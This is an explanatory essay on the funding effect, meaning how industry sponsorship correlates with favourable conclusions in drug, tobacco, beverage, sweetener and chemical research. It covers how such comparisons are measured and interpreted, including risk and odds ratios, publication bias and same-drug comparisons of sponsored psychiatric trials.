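# The funding effect: how sponsors influence the conclusions of research and advocacy

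## What the funding effect is and how it is measured

The funding effect is the tendency of research to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for it. Researchers have looked for it mainly where the tobacco, drug, food and drink, and chemical industries pay for studies of their own products. Its other names include funding bias and sponsorship bias, which Catalog of Bias' *Industry Sponsorship bias* treats as synonyms. A sponsor is whoever pays for a study, or a company that supplies something essential to it, such as the drug being tested.

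A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could influence a researcher's judgment, whether or not it does. A scientist who buys shares in a drug company has one from that day on. The funding effect, by contrast, is a pattern that becomes visible only when someone counts results across many studies. Knowing who paid for a single trial is not enough to know what it found. Sheldon Krimsky, a professor of environmental policy at Tufts University who wrote about the subject for years, says in *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* that the effect holds "on a population scale, not on a one-to-one determinative scale".

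Concerns about sponsors' influence long predate attempts to measure it. In 1917 Torald Sollmann, who sat on the American Medical Association's drug council, complained that firms based their claims on clinical reports they kept secret. Krimsky (2010), in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science*, links the delay in measurement to a lack of disclosure. The *New England Journal of Medicine* adopted a policy on authors' conflicts of interest only in 1984, and *JAMA* followed a year later. A first comparison, published by 1986, found that 33 of 37 controlled trials supported by a drug manufacturer favoured the new therapy over the traditional one, compared with 43 of 70 other trials.

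### Association, cause and error

Findings can correlate with funding without the funding causing the difference, and funding can cause a difference without making the sponsored finding wrong. People who write about the funding effect tend to conflate these three claims of correlation, causation and error.

Strictly, the funding effect is only a correlation between what research finds and the financial interests of its funders, as Hicks (2013) defines it in *The Funding Effect*. Krimsky moved towards this definition. In 2010 he defined the effect as an outcome in which commercial sponsorship of research "influences its findings", which assumes that sponsorship is the cause. Two years later, in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?*, Krimsky (2012) called it "merely a symptom" of whatever factors produce the difference in findings, and warned social scientists against treating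 bias as the default explanation.

Hicks repeats two other possible explanations for the funding effect from Krimsky's paper. Companies screen compounds for years before starting clinical trials and drop the weak and dangerous ones, so their trials may have favorable results because the drugs they test are good. Another possibility is that when a company tests another drug of a familiar type, it measures slightly different outcomes in slightly different patients, and the drug really does work better for those patients.

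The screening explanation only works where sponsors and independent researchers test different drugs, because a university team that tests the same drug is testing a compound that came through the same screening. In the other explanation, the company picked the patients and the outcome, so the money arguably did cause the favourable finding, but the finding is still correct. Catalog of Bias describes a less innocent version of this, in which the research question is posed so that "the answer is true but misleading".

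Other researchers are far less cautious than Krimsky. Lisa Bero was senior author of the largest review of sponsored drug and device studies, written for Cochrane, which compiles systematic reviews of health research. In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), she spoke of "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results and conclusions. Bero and Grundy add in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016) that the bias remains after controlling for other biases in the methods.

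If sponsored trials are as well randomised and blinded as the rest, sloppy method cannot explain their better results. But that control does not account for the choice of question, and Bero and Grundy name the framing of the question as one way money may act. Bero and Krimsky therefore disagree partly about what the word "bias" covers. Bero counts a convenient choice of question as bias, while Krimsky, at least on Hicks's account, lists some such choices among the explanations that need not involve bias. They disagree less than they seem to about what the counts can establish. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero said that comparisons of this kind demonstrate a funding bias but do not explain the mechanisms behind it. Other evidence is needed to show whether the money causes the difference.

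Claiming that sponsored studies are wrong requires still more evidence, because a disagreement with independent studies does not show which group is wrong. An independent trial, for example, can be too small to detect a real benefit. Trials that directly compare two companies' products provide better evidence. Catalog of Bias describes 95 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with one another or with an older treatment. When the maker of the newer drug paid, 66% of trials favoured the newer drug. When the maker of the older drug paid, 3 of 30 (10%) did. Both sets of results cannot be right about the same comparison, so either some are misleading or the companies were making different comparisons, perhaps using different doses or patients.

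*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* describes a debate over how readers should treat sponsored papers. One camp considers a financial conflict a reason for suspicion in itself, and the other wants people to judge research on scientific quality alone. Someone who accepts only that sponsorship is associated with conclusions that favor the sponsor can still side with the first camp. A reader usually cannot tell which explanation for that association applies to a particular paper, so the funder's name is some evidence of bias, though weak.

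### How researchers compare studies by funder

The basic tool for measuring the funding effect is a study of studies, sometimes called meta-research. Researchers pick a question, such as whether one class of drug works, and collect every paper on it that meets rules they fixed in advance. For each paper, they record who paid for it, then separately record the result (what the study measured) and the conclusion (what its authors say the result means). They then compare the sponsored papers with the rest.

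In the statin comparison, coders classed a result as favourable if the newer drug outperformed its competitor, inconclusive if the difference was not statistically significant, and unfavourable if the older drug won by a significant margin. This rule leaves little room for judgement, but conclusions have no such rule, so coders have to read the authors' prose and decide whether it amounts to an endorsement. Ideally, a colleague first removes the names, affiliations and funding statement, because coders who expect sponsored papers to be favourable tend to read them that way. Having two people code the papers independently and then settle their disagreements gives some further protection.

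Coding results and conclusions separately is useful because they can differ. In the 65 statin trials sponsored by the newer drug's maker, 66% of results were favourable but 79% of conclusions were, so in at least about eight trials the conclusions favoured the drug although the results did not. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) found something similar on a wider scale. Results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values the data can support) from 0.70 to 0.98. That estimate rests on six papers, and the interval nearly includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the evidence is only suggestive. The gap matters because systematic reviewers work from the results, while journalists and other readers short of time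 go to the conclusion.

### Reading the ratios

Suppose researchers find 100 sponsored studies of a sweetener and 100 others, and classify 80 of the sponsored ones and 60 of the others as favourable. There are two common ways to express the difference.

The risk ratio divides one share by the other: 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. Sponsored studies are a third more likely to be favourable. ("Risk" is a leftover from epidemiology, where the thing counted is usually a disease.)

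The odds ratio is calculated from the odds in each group, meaning the ratio of favourable to unfavourable conclusions. The odds are 80 to 20, or 4, for sponsored studies and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the others. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives an odds ratio of 2.67.

The risk ratio of 1.33 and the odds ratio of 2.67 both correctly describe the same 200 studies, but 2.67 does not mean "nearly three times as likely". The gap between the two ratios depends on how common favourable findings are. If 8 and 6 studies were favourable instead of 80 and 60, the risk ratio would still be 1.33, but the odds ratio would fall to 1.36. The risk ratio also changes with the outcome being counted. In the original example, sponsored studies are a third more likely to be favourable, but they are also half as likely to be unfavourable (20 against 40), which sounds much worse.

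Specialists also make mistakes when reporting the size of the funding effect. Catalog of Bias reports a comparison of 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the 31 whose authors had tobacco industry ties, 29 did not find harm, compared with 10 of the other 75. The risk ratio is 7 and the odds ratio is about 94. Yet both Catalog of Bias and Bero, at the National Academies workshop, described the reviews with industry ties as "almost 90 times more likely" not to find harm. That is impossible, because 90 times 13% is far more than 100%; the figure makes sense only as an odds ratio. The workshop proceedings also describe sponsored drug studies as "about 30 times more likely" to report significant benefits, but the Cochrane review they cite found a risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable results, which means 27% more likely.

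Readers therefore cannot rank published ratios of different kinds against each other. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for authors, cites an odds ratio of 5.3 for commercially funded trials recommending the experimental drug, adjusted for the size of the effect the trials measured. The Cochrane review's risk ratio for favourable conclusions was 1.34. The first is a ratio of odds and the second a ratio of shares, so although the first number is about four times the second, readers cannot tell how far apart the results are without the underlying counts.

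The ratios above measure how often findings are favourable, but researchers can also compare how large the reported benefits are. In a meta-analysis, which pools trials of one treatment for one condition, the commercially funded trials might together give an odds ratio of 0.60 for death on the treatment compared with no treatment, while the other trials give 0.75. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.80, and a value below 1 means that the commercial trials show the larger benefit. A meta-epidemiological study repeats this across many meta-analyses and averages the results. This design has the advantage of comparing trials of the same question, but its 0.80 is not on the same scale as the 1.33 or the 2.67.

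### Where the method is weak

All these comparisons rely on the studies someone can find, which are mostly published ones. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when studies with welcome results are published more often than others. Delaying unwelcome results counts too, as Medical Xpress (2010) notes. This bias could account for the whole difference in the sweetener example. If the sponsors ran 133 studies, 80 favourable and 53 not, and left 33 of the 53 unpublished, their true rate would be 60%, the same as everyone else's, but their published rate would be 80%, even if every paper were sound. The economist Tamar Oostrom told Drug Discovery News that most of the effect in her own drug-trial data disappeared once she included unpublished trials.

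Pre-registration means publicly recording a study and its planned outcomes before it begins. It helps researchers who measure the funding effect identify the studies sponsors started, including those they abandoned or whose results they disliked. ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, has existed since 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *Drug studies funded by industry are more likely to yield good news* (2010) explains that registering a protocol there before the first patient enrols makes it harder to publish some results and quietly drop others.

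Some papers do not say who paid for the research. The share of science and medical journals with a conflict-of-interest policy for authors rose from 16% to about 85% in surveys from 1997 to 2009 that Krimsky cites, so coders often cannot tell who funded older papers. How much this affects the measured funding effect varies. *Funding source, trial outcome and reporting quality* (Clifford, Moher and Barrowman, 2002) sorted 100 trials from leading medical journals by funder. Of the 44 funded by industry alone, 30 favoured the new treatment, against 15 of the 28 funded only by non-profits, a risk ratio of 1.27. Six more trials named no funder, and all six favoured the new treatment. The ratio would be 1.34 if industry paid for those six and 1.10 if non-profits did.

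Clifford and colleagues reported no significant association (p = 0.461, so chance alone would often produce a difference this large). I don't read this as evidence against the funding effect, because their ratio matches the one the Cochrane review later found in a far larger sample.

 A hundred trials are simply too few to settle a difference that small.

The evidence from veterinary medicine is more robust. *Sponsorship bias and quality of randomised controlled trials in veterinary medicine* covers 960 trial outcomes, 175 of them from trials with no stated funder. Outcomes were positive 57% of the time with pharmaceutical involvement and 35% of the time with other stated funding, a ratio of 1.63. Counting all 175 as having pharmaceutical involvement lowers the ratio to 1.45, and counting them all as having other funding raises it to 1.77, so the association holds either way.

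Two careful teams can get different ratios from the same papers, because coding takes judgment even when the funder is known. Clifford and colleagues had 22 trials with mixed funding, which could reasonably be grouped with industry-funded trials or counted separately, and eight whose outcome they classified as unclear. Some coders count a trial as sponsored if the company merely supplied the drug or employed one of the authors, while others require that the company paid for the trial.

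The hardest problem is that sponsored studies may address different questions from other studies. A drug can beat a placebo more easily than it can beat the best drug on the market, so if companies run more placebo trials, their results will look better even when every trial is honest and accurate. Coders can reduce this problem by matching studies on the comparison, the dose and the patients, but each added criterion shrinks the sample. Bero pointed out at the workshop that the method cannot give an answer when the companies that made a drug sponsored all the studies of it.

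## How often sponsored studies favour the sponsor in tobacco, drugs, beverages and chemicals

In all four industries, research with industry funding or ties favours the industry more often than other research does, from about a quarter more often in drug studies to 17 times as often in one small set of reviews of artificially sweetened drinks. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, so the figures can't be used to rank the industries by how badly they behave.

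### Drugs and medical devices

The largest body of evidence concerns drugs. Lundh and colleagues searched for papers up to early 2015 and pooled 75 that had each compared sponsored studies with others. In the 25 papers that covered efficacy results, meaning whether the treatment worked, sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). In the 29 that covered conclusions, sponsored studies had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies had favourable efficacy results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

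The evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, and the risk ratio was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues summarise this as "similar harms results", which is too reassuring, because the data are compatible with sponsored studies having favourable safety findings a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often. The team rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

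Sloppier trials do not seem to explain why sponsored studies favour the sponsor. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on several standard items for judging a trial's risk of bias: whether patients were allocated at random, whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join, how many patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported every outcome they measured. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding (1.05 to 1.50, from 13 papers), which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Blinding stops hopeful patients and doctors from influencing the measurements, so if anything it should have made the sponsored results less favourable.

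Lundh and colleagues found no sign that the link between sponsorship and conclusions differed between drugs and devices, although only four papers allowed that comparison. Another 19 papers compared the size of the benefit instead of counting favourable studies. They reported it too differently for the team to pool the results, so the review does not establish how much larger the benefits in sponsored trials are.

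An older figure for drugs looks far bigger but may describe much the same gap. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) cites a pooled analysis by Bekelman and colleagues that found an odds ratio of 3.6 (2.63 to 4.91) for pro-industry conclusions. If 65% of independent studies have favourable conclusions, their odds are 1.86 to 1. Multiplying by 3.6 gives odds of 6.7 to 1 for sponsored studies, or 87%, which is 1.34 times 65%.

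Evidence on more recent trials is less precise. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* describes an analysis of 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018. Industry funded 68% of them, 59% had industry authors, and industry analysts worked on 47%. The researchers, from Sapienza University of Rome and Stanford, found that industry-sponsored studies typically favoured the sponsor, but cautioned that this does not necessarily prove bias. Trials often favour the new treatment whoever funds them, so judging whether sponsorship made a difference would require the rate of favourable results among the 32% without industry funding.

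### Tobacco

The best-known tobacco count covers 106 review articles on passive smoking and gives an odds ratio of about 94. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero explains that she and her co-author Barnes tested several explanations at once. They predicted that reviews finding no harm would tend to be of poor quality, appear in conference proceedings without peer review, and have authors with tobacco industry ties. They also recorded each review's topic and year. Only the industry ties were associated with the conclusion. Of the 39 reviews that found no harm, 29 had authors with ties, compared with 2 of the 67 that found harm.

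The odds ratio is imprecise, though. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval from about 19 to 458. The interval is so wide because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm. If three had, the odds ratio would be 61, and if only one had, it would be 195. The risk ratio of 7 is more precise, with an interval of roughly 3.9 to 12.6.

The tobacco industry argued that independent reviews of this kind exaggerated the danger of passive smoking because journals prefer to publish statistically significant results. Such publication bias may have made passive smoking look more dangerous than it is, but reviewers with and without industry ties were drawing on the same published studies. The bias therefore does not explain why the two groups disagreed, unless the reviewers with ties were almost alone in correcting for it.

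Bero and colleagues also compared 297 articles from symposia on passive smoking with a random sample of 100 journal articles. Forty-six percent of the symposium articles agreed with the industry's position that tobacco is not harmful, compared with 20% of the journal articles, a risk ratio of 2.3. The study grouped articles by place of publication rather than by funder, which would have been difficult because only 22% of the symposium articles disclosed their funding. But the industry sponsored six of the 11 symposia, and 35% of the symposium articles had industry-affiliated authors, compared with 6% of the journal articles.

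These counts cover literature from before the late 1990s. Tobacco companies have remained active in science since then, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, an analysis of publication records, finds them increasingly involved in research.

### Beverages

Lesser and colleagues examined 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk, all from 1999 to 2003. Two researchers classified the conclusions from text without the authors, journal or sponsor, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the articles, so none of them could match funders to findings. This separation was useful because the third researcher worked at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group.

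Only 111 of the articles named a funder. Lesser and colleagues excluded those with mixed funding, which left 76 articles for the main comparison. Articles funded entirely by industry had 7.61 times the odds (1.27 to 45.73) of reaching a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion, compared with articles that had no industry funding. Grouping neutral conclusions with favourable ones gave an odds ratio of 6.18 (1.20 to 31.92). Both intervals begin close to 1, so the data would also fit a modest difference.

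In 35 of the studies, which were interventional, researchers gave people a drink or one of its components, or exposed human tissue to it, and measured the response. None of the 16 industry-funded interventional studies had an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 others (37%). The industry-funded studies were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as the others to avoid an unfavourable conclusion, a risk ratio not far above those for drugs.

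*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. The reviews gave 18 conclusions, because one reached different conclusions for adults and children. Two coders who did not know about the reviewers' ties to the food industry classified the conclusions and agreed on 93% of them. Reviewers with industry ties concluded that the evidence did not establish a link in 5 of 6 cases, compared with 2 of 12 for reviewers without ties, a risk ratio of 5.00 (1.29 to 19.34). Adjusting for the year and the journal's standing barely changed the ratio.

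The sixth review with ties, which did link sugary drinks to weight, had a connection to an Institute for Public Health and Water Research. If that institute had an interest in people drinking water, all six reviews reached conclusions that suited the organisations they had ties to. However, two of the five reviews that found no clear link have the same lead author, so this already small sample contains fewer than six independent reviews.

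Counting the conclusions of these reviews exaggerates how much their results differ. One review with a tie to the American Beverage Association pooled studies of children and estimated that each extra serving of sugary drink was associated with a rise of 0.03 in body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres), with a 95% interval of −0.01 to 0.07. A later review without industry ties estimated a rise of 0.06 in children, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.10. The intervals overlap over more than half their length, yet the first team called the association "near zero" and the second concluded that sugary drinks promote weight gain.

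Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their count alone which group of reviewers was right. They think the reviewers without ties were right, partly because the two largest and best randomised trials in children support an effect on weight.

Artificially sweetened drinks make a useful test because sweetener makers benefit from findings that the drinks help people control their weight, while sugar companies benefit from the opposite finding. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, collected 31 reviews of the question. All four reviews with money from the sweetener industry had favourable conclusions, while all four with money from its competitors, the sugar and water industries, had unfavourable ones. Findings in the statin trials also reversed depending on which company paid.

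Three of the 4 reviews funded by sweetener makers reported favourable results, against 1 of the 23 with no known industry funding, a risk ratio of 17.25 (2.34 to 127.29). All 4 reached favourable conclusions, against 15 of the 23, a risk ratio of 1.52 (1.14 to 2.06). The difference between the two ratios comes partly from the coding rules. Mandrioli and colleagues counted an inconclusive verdict as a favourable conclusion, since it suits a company accused of causing harm. But 12 of the 31 reviews presented their results too confusingly to classify, and they counted these as not favourable when calculating the risk ratio. An independent review with confusing results and an inconclusive verdict could therefore count as not favourable on results but favourable on conclusions.

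Thirteen of the 23 comparison reviews named no funder. Without them, the ratio for results falls to 7.5 (1.07 to 52.37) and the ratio for conclusions falls to 1.42 (0.95 to 2.14). Chance can then no longer be ruled out as the explanation for the difference in conclusions.

Mandrioli and colleagues also searched public databases, CVs and disclosures in other articles for the reviewers' own financial ties to food and drink companies. They found ties for 22 of the 31 reviews, and 13 of those 22 had not disclosed them. Conclusions were favourable in 18 of the 22 reviews by authors with ties and in 1 of the other 9, a risk ratio of 7.36 (1.15 to 47.22). The original article misprinted that 1 as a 4, which Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020) fixed in *Correction*. The ratio did not change.

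The four exceptions among the 22 were the reviews funded by competitors. Subtracting the industry-funded reviews from the published totals leaves 14 reviews that had no known industry sponsor but whose authors had industry ties, and all 14 reached favourable conclusions. The ratio by sponsor was so small because most reviews in the supposedly independent comparison group had authors with ties to the industry. If that happens elsewhere, counts that rely on the funding statement will understate how closely conclusions follow financial interests.

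According to Lesser and colleagues, a count of articles on olestra, a fat substitute, found that 80% of authors who supported olestra had a financial relationship with its manufacturer, compared with 21% of neutral authors and 11% of critics.

The sweetener figures warrant caution because the same two researchers extracted the reviews' conclusions, funding and author ties, whereas Lesser and colleagues gave those tasks to different people. Bero also co-wrote the passive smoking count and the Cochrane review, so the three matching results do not come from fully independent teams.

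### Chemicals

The divide is even sharper in safety studies of aspartame, a sweetener that is also a synthetic chemical whose toxicity regulators have to judge. Mandrioli and colleagues cite Walton's sample, in which every industry-sponsored study concluded that aspartame was safe, while 92% of the independently funded ones identified adverse effects. If the remaining 8% found it safe, the risk ratio is about 12.

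They also cite Millstone's analysis of the studies in a European Food Safety Authority re-evaluation of aspartame. Industry had sponsored 97% of the studies that reported no harm and none of those that indicated possible harm. These percentages do not give a risk ratio, which requires the share of industry-sponsored and independent studies that reached each finding. Suppose 100 studies reported no harm, 3 of them independent. Millstone's percentages would be the same whether another 3 independent studies indicated harm or another 30 did, although the independent studies would be evenly split in the first case and would overwhelmingly indicate harm in the second.

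Neither count shows that aspartame is dangerous. Companies seeking approval for a chemical tend to run the standard toxicity tests that regulators ask for, while academics are freer to look for unusual effects in small experiments, and some of the effects they find will be false alarms. Journal editors may also find an alarming result more interesting than another reassuring one. The counts do not separate these possibilities from the sponsor's influence.

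### A null result on infant formula

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) found no significant association between funding and overall conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula. The trials tested added probiotics (live bacteria meant to benefit health), prebiotics (ingredients that feed such bacteria) or both. Industry funded 40 trials, other bodies funded 11, and 16 did not name a funder.

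The overall conclusion favoured the product in 32 of the 40 industry trials (80%) and 7 of the 11 independent ones (64%). This is a risk ratio of 1.26, almost the same as the Cochrane figure for drug results. Because there were only 11 independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.78 to 2.02, and the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubling. The p-value of 0.505 that Mugambi and colleagues report comes from a test across all three funding groups and four kinds of conclusion, which divides the small sample further and does not directly compare 80% with 64%. Their statement that funding "did not influence the majority of outcomes" is therefore stronger than their data justify.

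A better reason to doubt a large funding effect is that most trials found no significant difference in individual outcomes between the supplemented formula and the control, whoever funded the trial. Industry-funded trials also had less missing data.

Funding did make a significant difference in two comparisons. Four of the 8 industry trials that measured antibiotic use found a reduction, but none of the 6 independent ones did. Fourteen of the 37 industry trials that measured weight gain reached a positive conclusion about it, compared with none of the 7 independent ones, although only 2 of the 37 had found a statistically significant benefit. Those positive conclusions may be spin, but a finding of no difference can also be good news, because parents and regulators want to know that babies on a new formula grow normally. Mugambi and colleagues also ran dozens of such tests, and a few would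 be significant by chance.

### The counts side by side

An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published counts. "Industry" covers both sponsorship and authors' ties to industry. Each share is the proportion favourable to the industry concerned.

| What the researchers compared | Industry v other | Measure | Value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices, efficacy results, 25 papers (Lundh and colleagues) | pooled | Risk ratio | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
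| Drugs and devices, conclusions, 29 papers (same review) | pooled | Risk ratio | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) |
| Drugs and devices, harms, 4 papers (same review) | pooled | Risk ratio | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) |
| Passive smoking, 106 reviews, by author ties (Bero) | 29/31 v 10/75 | Risk ratio | 7.0* (3.9–12.6*) |
| Same 106 reviews | 29/31 v 10/75 | Odds ratio | 94* (19–458*) |
| Soft drinks, juice and milk, articles without neutral conclusions (Lesser and colleagues) | adjusted | Odds ratio | 7.61 (1.27–45.73) |
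| Interventional studies of the same drinks, not unfavourable | 16/16 v 12/19* | Risk ratio | 1.6* |
| Sugary drinks and weight, 18 conclusions of reviews (Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues) | 5/6 v 2/12 | Risk ratio | 5.00 (1.29–19.34) |
| Artificially sweetened drinks, results of reviews (Mandrioli and colleagues) | 3/4 v 1/23 | Risk ratio | 17.25 (2.34–127.29) |
| Same topic, conclusions by sponsor | 4/4 v 15/23 | Risk ratio | 1.52 (1.14–2.06) |
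| Same topic, conclusions by author ties | 18/22 v 1/9 | Risk ratio | 7.36 (1.15–47.22) |
| Aspartame safety, Walton's sample (cited by Mandrioli and colleagues) | 100% v 8%* | Risk ratio | about 12* |
| Infant formula, conclusions of trials (Mugambi and colleagues) | 32/40 v 7/11 | Risk ratio | 1.26* (0.78–2.02*) |

### Why the gaps look larger for harm and for review articles

The risk ratios differ partly because no group can be favourable more than 100% of the time, so each ratio has a ceiling that depends on the comparison group. Only 13% of reviews by authors without tobacco ties found passive smoking harmless, so the highest possible ratio was 7.5, and the actual ratio was 7. Among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks without known industry funding, 65% had favourable conclusions, so the ratio could not exceed about 1.5. It reached that limit because all four reviews funded by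 sweetener makers were favourable. Almost all the industry-linked reviews were favourable in both fields, but the tobacco ratio was more than four times the sweetener ratio.

Sponsored drug studies fall further short of the 100% ceiling than sponsored tobacco studies do. If 60% of independent drug studies are favourable, the share for sponsored studies could be up to 40 percentage points higher, but a risk ratio of 1.27 makes it only 16 points higher. The ceiling therefore cannot fully explain the difference between drugs and tobacco.

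One likely difference is what each industry needs from research. A company selling a drug has to show that it works, so an inconclusive trial is a failure. A company defending a product against claims of harm often needs only doubt. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 tobacco industry meeting that proposed teams of scientists around the world "to keep the controversy alive". Doubt is easier to sustain when the harm is a modest increase in risk. A large European study estimated that lung cancer risk was 16% higher among non-smokers married to smokers, an increase small enough that a motivated critic can blame something else. Consistent with this difference, Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues and Mandrioli and colleagues both coded "not enough evidence" as a conclusion that suits the industry.

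Reviews also leave more to the author's judgement than trials do. A trial has a protocol and a statistical test, and its authors have to explain away a result they dislike. A reviewer decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues found that reviews of sugary drinks had included different sets of studies, and that their stated criteria accounted for only some of the variation. Of the 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, only 6 had a comprehensive search strategy and only 2 had more than one person selecting the studies.

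The dispute over harm and the use of reviews usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The interventional studies of soft drinks, juice and milk come closest to separating them, because they were experiments on products with disputed health effects. Their ratio of about 1.6 is closer to the figure for drugs than to the 5 for reviews of sugary drinks, which suggests that the freedom reviewers have explains a good part of the gap. But this evidence comes from only 35 studies. Small numbers of studies are also the most likely to produce extreme ratios, and journals may prefer striking funding effects, just as they prefer striking drug trials.

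## Whether the money causes the difference

Sponsored studies may favour the sponsor because its money changed the findings, or because sponsors and independent researchers study different things. To separate these explanations, researchers need to estimate what a study would have found if someone else had paid for it. Different parties have often paid for trials of the same drugs, and comparing those trials gives an approximate answer.

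### Rival explanations

Companies may get better results because they screen out weak drugs before trials begin, as Krimsky suggested, or because they choose weaker comparators. Timing could also produce a gap between sponsored and independent trials. Makers sponsor most trials of a drug before approval, and almost none thirty years later. Suppose ten equally good drugs each go through a few trials, and regulators approve the three that happen to do best. The early trials of those three, which their makers paid for, overstate how good the drugs are. Later trials, more of them independent, will tend to give less impressive and more accurate results. This effect, called regression to the mean, would make sponsored trials look better even if every researcher behaved identically.

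Simple comparisons by funder mix these explanations together. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials from 2013 to 2015. In its cancer trials, patients on the tested treatment had 1.89 times the control group's odds of a favourable outcome when funding was for-profit (95% interval 1.65 to 2.17), and 1.13 times when it was non-profit (0.87 to 1.43). Companies and charities may have been testing different cancer treatments against different controls, which could explain the gap. The same analysis found no difference by funder in trials of devices and procedures.

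### The same drugs under different sponsors

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. Her first example is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth launched in 1993 and repeatedly tested against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

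Oostrom started from two large meta-analyses, one of antidepressants and one of antipsychotics, whose authors had gathered every double-blind trial they could find. Of their 732 trials, her main analysis uses the 509 published ones for which she could establish both the sponsor and the results. These trials had 1,215 arms, or groups of patients on one treatment. She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's maker or marketer paid for the trial, employed one of the authors, supplied the data through its website, or appeared in the paper's acknowledgements or conflict-of-interest statement.

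A drug counts as sponsored here if its own maker funded the trial. If Wyeth pays for a comparison of Effexor and Prozac, only the Effexor arm is sponsored. All but 54 of the 509 trials had at least one sponsored arm, so any unsponsored drug in those trials was tested with another company's funding. Oostrom's comparison therefore reflects how companies treat both their own drugs and their competitors' drugs.

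Her calculation is easiest to follow with paroxetine, an antidepressant, tested against a placebo. When the maker sponsored the trial, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% of patients on the placebo. Without the maker's sponsorship, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo. The sponsorship effect is the difference between paroxetine's two leads:

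(47 − 31) − (25 − 23) = 14 percentage points

The 22-point difference between 47% and 25% is misleading on its own, because patients on the placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, by 8 points, which the drug cannot explain.

The paroxetine figure is weaker than it looks. Oostrom's *Online Appendix* lists 29 sponsored paroxetine arms and only one unsponsored arm, so a single unlucky trial could account for the 14 points. Of the 30 antidepressant comparisons in the appendix, 26 have only one arm on at least one side. The other four all favour the sponsored drug, by 2 to 11 points. With the antipsychotics included, 31 of 42 comparisons favour the sponsored drug, although some share trials.

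Her case therefore depends on pooling the comparisons, which she does with a regression. In simplified form it is:

reported lead = baseline for this drug against this comparator + β × (1 if the drug's maker is involved, 0 if not) + controls + error

Each pair of drug and comparator has its own baseline, so β, the sponsorship effect, reflects only differences between trials of the same pair. The estimate controls for the period of publication and the rating scale the psychiatrists used. Pairs whose sponsorship never varies give no information about β, so the estimate comes from 348 of the 509 trials.

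Depression and schizophrenia trials use different scales, so Oostrom converts results into standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary across arms. She measures each drug's lead over the placebo or, if there was no placebo, over the least effective drug. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's lead, which is 49% of the average lead of 0.35. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial (the average was 39%) and 10 points more likely to be the best by a statistically significant margin (the average was 24%).

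A drug does better in its maker's trials than in those of other companies. Differences between company and university trials would not explain this, though companies might run better trials, with closer monitoring and fewer dropouts, and better trials might detect larger benefits. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 83% of the average lead when she used only industry-funded trials, and 39% when she compared industry-funded trials with unsponsored ones.

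A larger effect within industry makes sense. If Wyeth pays for a trial instead of Eli Lilly, the incentive to favour Prozac is replaced by one to favour Effexor. If a government agency pays instead, the incentive to favour Prozac disappears, but the agency has no stake in Effexor either. But the two estimates are imprecise and their intervals overlap heavily, so the data do not establish that the effects differ in size.

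The table shows how Oostrom's estimate changes with the comparison. The intervals are calculated from her standard errors.

| Comparison (Oostrom) | Sponsorship effect (95% interval) | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| Any sponsored arm with any other arm | 0.38 (0.31 to 0.44) | 0.45 |
| Same drug | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.27) | 0.45 |
| Same drug and same comparator (main estimate) | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 0.35 |
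| Main estimate, adjusted for years since approval | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.35 |
| Main estimate, trials after approval only | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.25) | 0.43 |
| Main estimate, larger trials given more weight | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.18) | 0.30 |
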